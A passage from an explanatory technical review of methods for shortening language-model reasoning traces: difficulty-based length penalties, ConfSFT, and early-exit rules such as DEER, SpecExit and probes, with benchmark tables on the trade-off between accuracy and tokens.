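Even so, after training, Qwen3-4B's responses were 67% shorter on school mathematics, 57% shorter on MATH and only 20% shorter on the 2025 AIME, and accuracy was similar or higher. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model adapts to difficulty. A simpler explanation is that the penalty stops growing at 4,500 tokens. AIME responses averaged 7,442 tokens before training and 5,950 after, so a typical response could shrink by a thousand tokens without changing the penalty. The researchers also limited responses to about 8,000 tokens,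 which probably cut off many of the original model's AIME attempts. This would make the saving look smaller and could explain much of the rise in AIME accuracy from 27% to 43%. They didn't compare their method with a penalty that ignores difficulty, so it's unclear how much the difficulty score contributed.

In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to say, unprompted, whether a problem is easy or hard before solving it. They fine-tuned it on easy problems paired with short solutions from an ordinary model, and hard problems paired with long traces from a reasoning model. Each easy solution began with "This is a simple question, let's think quickly", and each hard one with a sentence saying that the problem seemed difficult and needed thorough thought. They then trained the model to notice redundant checks and loops in its traces and move on. They report savings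 of over 70% of tokens on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones without loss of performance.

Before any training, Liu and colleagues inserted these opening sentences by hand. This shortened responses much more than a similar instruction in the prompt did, particularly when the sentence matched the problem's real difficulty. A model's own statement about a problem can therefore affect how long it thinks, as the confident sentences did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

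Both difficulty-based methods give every attempt at a problem the same label, so a model can do well in training by recognizing types of question.

ConfSFT's labels can differ between attempts at the same problem and change within a single trace, so it is possible for the model to learn to respond to its own state. To check, researchers could run the same-problem test proposed earlier, forcing answers at the same early point, both before and after training. If ConfSFT works as intended, the number of tokens written after that point should follow the model's confidence more closely after training.

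## Stopping the thinking early on a confidence signal

ConfSFT shortens traces by training the model, while early exit leaves the model unchanged. In early exit, a separate program checks a confidence signal while the model thinks and ends the trace once the signal is high enough. Developers use it to save tokens, but it also tests how well the model stops on its own. If a program that reads only the model's probabilities or hidden states can end the thinking sooner without losing accuracy, the model had information that it didn't use to stop.

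### The procedure

An early-exit method involves four choices:

1. The signal, such as answer confidence or the output of a probe.
2. The points at which to check it. Many signals are too expensive to compute at every token, so programs check at hesitation words, at paragraph breaks or every few dozen tokens.
3. The threshold. Developers try several values on held-out problems, which they keep separate from the final test.
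4. How to produce the answer after the stop. Usually the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the model answers from what it has written so far. Some programs take the answer from a probe instead.

The table shows the third step with invented figures. The last column subtracts the penalty of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per token from earlier sections.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus penalty |
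|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 93.0% | 4,000 | 85.0 |
| 0.99 | 92.8% | 3,200 | 86.4 |
| 0.95 | 92.0% | 2,600 | 86.8 |
| 0.80 | 88.0% | 1,500 | 85.0 |

The best threshold here is 0.95, but the developers needed the correct answers to the held-out problems to find it. The threshold will also fail on new problems if the same confidence corresponds to a different accuracy there. For example, a confidence of 0.95 might go with 98% accuracy on school sums but 60% on olympiad problems.

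### Answer confidence at hesitation words

DEER, the method from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, forces a trial answer at each "Wait" and ends the thinking if the confidence in that answer passes a threshold. It requires no training.

Hosseini and colleagues compared ConfSFT with DEER on four models. The table shows the results for Nemotron-Nano-8B. Its last two columns give, in percentage points, the value of the saved tokens at the usual penalty and the accuracy lost.

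| Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, DEER | Value of saved tokens | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 89.2% | 1,192 | 765 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.5% | 39.8% | 11,325 | 9,076 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 52.5% | 49.8% | 7,338 | 5,712 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 44.2% | 17.4% | 11,761 | 1,731 | 20.1 | 26.8 |
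| HumanEval (programming) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 3,600 | 511 | 6.2 | 42.6 |

On school mathematics, DEER cuts 36% of the tokens and loses less than three points of accuracy, but the traces are short, so it saves only 427 tokens. On AIME, it saves a smaller percentage but five times as many tokens, and the overall result favors DEER.

On the programming problems, DEER cuts about 85% of the tokens, but accuracy falls from 44% to 17% on one set and from 90% to 47% on the other. A forced answer suits mathematics because the answer is a number of a few tokens. A model that has already worked it out can state it at once, and the probabilities of those tokens give some indication of how sure it is. For a programming problem, the answer is a whole program. A prompt for a short final answer can produce a fragment, and the model's confidence in a fragment is little evidence of whether the program would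 work.

The geometric mean of the token probabilities can hide one doubtful token in a short answer and several in a long one. Suppose a model writes a 60-token program, giving 58 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 and the two where it chooses the method a probability of 0.3 each. The geometric mean is 0.951, which passes a threshold of 0.95, although the model would write exactly this program only 5% of the time.

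Stopping early also does more damage on code than on mathematics. When thinking stops on a mathematics problem, the model mostly has to copy an answer from its trace. On a coding problem it still has to write the program, perhaps without having thought about unusual inputs. An average of 511 tokens on HumanEval leaves room for little more than the program itself.

DEER doesn't always collapse on code. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested it on HumanEval+, which has HumanEval's problems with stricter checks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 20% fewer tokens and lost 4.3 points, while an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model used 33% fewer and gained 4.9. These models differ from Nemotron, and the prompts or thresholds may have differed too, so a developer can't assume either result.

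The threshold failed in the other direction on GPT-OSS-20B. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, DEER saved only 2.5% of that model's tokens on average and none on mathematics and science. The model writes "Wait" more than 20 times per trace, which gave DEER plenty of chances to stop, so the model's trial answers must rarely have passed the threshold.

Fewer tokens also don't guarantee a faster answer, because each trial answer takes computation. In the *SpecExit* tests on school mathematics, DEER cut the Qwen3 model's tokens by 32% but took 48% longer to run.

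### Repeated answers, entropy and attention

Dynasor-CoT also forces answers but ignores their probabilities. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking*, it interrupts the model at regular intervals, such as every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and stops the thinking when the answer has stayed the same several times in a row. The required number of repeats serves as the threshold. In the invented trace from the section on the settled point, the forced answers were 50, 53, 53, 47, 53 and then 47 four times. Stopping after two equal answers in a row gives 53, which is wrong, while stopping after three gives the correct 47 but saves only the last of the eight steps.

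Another group of methods stops when the entropy of the trial answer is low. In the version that *The Zero-Step Thinking* gives, each token of the answer contributes $-p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is its probability. Thinking ends when the average contribution is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible value:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -p_t \log_2 p_t \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{e \ln 2}$$

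The contribution is largest, about 0.53 bits, at a probability of 0.37. It falls below that point, so a token with a probability of 0.10 counts the same as one with 0.73 (0.33 bits each). The most likely token seldom has a probability as low as 0.10, but when it does, the model is very unsure, and this rule treats it as fairly confident. Full entropy would avoid this because it includes the other possible tokens.

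Li and colleagues show that a confidence threshold of 0.95 can stop the thinking too early or too late. On a hard problem the model was overconfident and stopped with a wrong answer, and on an easy one it stayed below the threshold and kept going over work it had finished. Their method, ASAG, therefore also uses the attention entropy described in the section on measurement. It stops at the first "wait" if confidence is high, but after that it also requires attention entropy to have fallen by a set percentage.

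When attention has narrowed but confidence is low, ASAG also mixes a little of the trial answer's probability into the probabilities of the model's next words. If the model attends more to its previous attempt than to the current one, ASAG inserts a sentence stating that the earlier reasoning was wrong and that the model should try a different approach. After a set number of these restarts, it ends the thinking. On Qwen3-8B, ASAG used nearly 40% fewer tokens than the unmodified model, and average accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from the restarts, so the results don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

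### Stopping on a probe

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to estimate whether each intermediate answer was correct and stopped the thinking once the estimate passed a threshold. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without loss of accuracy. The probe was poorly calibrated on problems harder than its training set, so the same threshold would be hard to use on them.

The probe that Boppana and colleagues trained to predict the model's final answer can also supply that answer. When it is confident enough, the program takes its prediction, and the model writes nothing more. This is fast, but it works only for questions with a fixed list of options. The researchers report two sets of savings for DeepSeek-R1:

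| Place in the paper | MMLU-Redux (easy) | GPQA (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Up to 80%, with similar accuracy | Up to 30%, with similar accuracy |
| Section on early exit | 68% at a threshold of 95%, keeping 97% of accuracy | 50% at a threshold of 80%, keeping 97% of accuracy |

The two sets of figures differ in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, and Boppana and colleagues don't explain why. The abstract's figures could come from different thresholds, with a looser one for easy questions and a stricter one for hard questions. A threshold below 95% would save more on MMLU-Redux, and one above 80% would save less on GPQA. The figures with stated thresholds are safer to quote. "Keeping 97% of accuracy" is relative, so a model that was right 90% of the time would drop to about 87%.

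Even these figures come from a different threshold for each benchmark, and when the questions are mixed, it is unclear which one to apply. The thresholds also depend on the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same kind of probe was well calibrated on the easy questions but overconfident on the hard ones.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to find the point where a model settles on its final answer. At the end of each sentence, the probe classifies the model as having no answer, a passing guess or its final answer, and the program stops the thinking after a set number of consecutive "final answer" labels. Their abstract gives a saving of up to 55% with negligible loss. That figure matches a table that measures how well the probe locates the settled point, not accuracy. One of the table's two 55% entries is for Gemma 4 on MATH, where the probe fired too early in 16% of traces and never fired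 in 25%.

Their accuracy test gives smaller savings. On MATH, stopping at the first "final answer" label saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Requiring five labels in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Full traces were right about 80% of the time, so the two rules lost about 9 and 1.6 points. GPT-OSS-20B's traces on these problems were typically under 900 tokens long, so a 26% saving is worth at most half a point at the usual penalty, and even the five-label rule loses more accuracy than the saving is worth. It should do better on long traces, but on a set of logic puzzles accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a 6% saving.

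Scalena and colleagues also tried cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. This lost more accuracy than their probe did for the same reduction in length, which suggests that the probe detects something about the individual trace and doesn't just benefit from most traces being too long.

### Signals from speculative decoding

DEER's forced answers slow the model down by interrupting it. SpecExit avoids this by using speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the large model checks them in parallel, which is faster than writing them one by one. The draft model works from the large model's hidden states, so SpecExit also trains it to predict confidence, progress through the reasoning and the number of thinking tokens remaining.

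Yang and colleagues made the training labels by inserting the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph of a complete trace in turn. They defined the end of the useful reasoning as the first point where the model gave the same answer as in its original response. The progress label rises from 0 to 1 as the trace approaches that point, and the remaining-length label counts down to it.

The program smooths the three signals so that one odd reading doesn't end the thinking:

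$$s_t = \beta x_t + (1-\beta)\, s_{t-1}$$

where $x_t$ is the new reading, $s_t$ the smoothed value and $\beta$ the weight on the new reading. With $\beta = 0.2$, a jump from 0.5 to 1.0 moves the smoothed value only to 0.6. When the smoothed signals pass their thresholds at a paragraph break, the program ends the thinking there.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens | R1-Distill-8B: accuracy | R1-Distill-8B: tokens |
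|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% → 93.8% | −54% | 76.4% → 75.3% | −67% |
| MATH | 96.6% → 96.8% | −29% | 81.8% → 80.6% | −71% |
| AIME | 86.7% → 90.0% | −9% | 36.7% → 36.7% | −63% |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9% → 89.6% | −15% | 74.4% → 81.7% | −51% |
| GPQA | 68.7% → 68.7% | −22% | 43.6% → 46.0% | −23% |

SpecExit's headline result, a 66% saving in tokens, is for the distilled model on school mathematics, compared with ordinary speculative decoding. The Qwen3 model saved much less on most benchmarks, though it finished the school problems in about half the time it needed without SpecExit. Accuracy held up on code, which fits the explanation that DEER failed because it asks for a short answer in the middle of the thinking, as SpecExit doesn't do this.

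### Earlier answers or just earlier stops

A shorter trace can mean that the model reached its answer sooner, or only that it stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, distinguished these cases by comparing pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they forced an answer.

The first test gave Qwen3-14B a token limit and asked it to be concise. Its traces became 12 to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit had little effect. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Compared at the same length, accuracy on GPQA changed by −0.5 to +1.3 points, so the model was mostly stopping sooner.

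A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, raised accuracy after 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. In pairs where both runs were still thinking, the gain was 2.7 points, so this instruction does seem to have led the model to some answers earlier. After 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

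OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a setting for reasoning effort. Answers from completed low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort runs cut at the same length. But most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from low-effort runs that had already finished. When both runs were still going, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could also reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish.

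An early-exit program can only stop the model sooner, because it doesn't change the text before the stop. It should therefore be compared with a plain token limit that gives the same average length, and only the gain over that limit is evidence that the signal matters. Carlon and colleagues also found that wrong early answers often had a high probability, so a confidence threshold would stop the model on many of them.

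Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, give an idea of how many tokens stopping sooner could save. They divided finished traces by the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 at points of high next-token entropy. On 500 MATH problems, dropping the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, a difference of one problem. Dropping the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The model's responses to MATH problems average about 3,900 tokens, so at the usual penalty the tokens saved by the first cut are worth about 2.1 points, against a 0.2-point loss in accuracy. Those saved by the second are worth 5.3 points, against a loss of 8.6. But these cuts were made on finished traces, and a program that monitors a trace as it grows can't know which segment will be the last.

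### Deciding before any thinking

*The Zero-Step Thinking* moves the confidence check to before the model starts thinking. The program inserts a ready-made thought, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and computes the signal. If the signal is high enough, the model answers without thinking. At this point the signal can only reflect the question, since the model hasn't tried to solve it yet.

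The table shows results for the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 on GPQA, where it answered 47.5% of questions correctly with thinking and 19.2% without. The last column, calculated from those two figures, gives the accuracy we would expect if the program skipped thinking on the same share of questions, picked at random.

| Signal | Questions without thinking | Accuracy | Expected from random choice |
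|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Repeated answers | 53.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| The model's own judgment of whether to think | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Entropy of the trial answer | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |
| Correctness probe | 6.6% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| Answer confidence (DEER) | 4.0% | 47.0% | 46.4% |

The first three signals, which rely on prompting the model, did no better than picking questions at random. Entropy did 8 points better than chance, so this model's probabilities contain some information about which questions it can answer without thinking. The probe and DEER skipped thinking on too few questions to tell whether they beat chance.

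On the 32-billion-parameter version, DEER skipped thinking on 74% of the GPQA questions instead of 4%, but saved almost no tokens. Even with thinking skipped on every question, the model averaged 6,576 tokens, compared with 6,690 normally, and was just as accurate. It apparently reasoned at length in the answer instead, so inserting an end-of-thinking marker doesn't guarantee that a model stops reasoning.

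### What a successful outside rule shows

One strong argument supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that models make poor use of what they encode. A confidence threshold is the same for every problem, so it can't by itself distinguish a finished trace from an unfinished one. When a rule such as DEER beats a fixed length limit with the same average length, the information that distinguishes the traces must come from the model's own probabilities, which its usual stopping didn't fully use.

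One objection is that people set the threshold using the correct answers, which the model doesn't have while it thinks. How much this matters depends on the method. A correctness probe can have thousands of weights, all learned from answers marked right or wrong, so it may have learned signs of error that are unrelated to the model's uncertainty. SpecExit and the probes of Boppana and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues learned from the model's own answers, so for them the correct answers matter mainly when choosing a threshold. That choice still matters. DEER, for example, stopped Nemotron far too early on code and hardly ever stopped GPT-OSS.

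But reinforcement learning also uses thousands of marked answers, so a model could have learned a suitable stopping point in training. A reward that ignores length gives it little reason to learn one. The model's failure to use the information may therefore reflect what developers rewarded more than what the model can do.

A model isn't using its own uncertainty when an outside rule stops its thinking. DEER acts only when the model is about to write "Wait" and continue, so every stop overrides the model's choice. The more thinking a rule can cut without losing accuracy, the less the model itself was using the rule's confidence signal.

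Small savings don't necessarily mean that a model already stops at the right time. DEER saved almost nothing on GPT-OSS-20B, but on MATH the settled-point probe would have cut a median of 35% of the same model's thinking, so DEER may have used the wrong signal or threshold.

This also suggests a test of ConfSFT. If learning to predict its confidence taught a model to stop thinking once it was confident, DEER should cut less of the model's thinking after the training than before.
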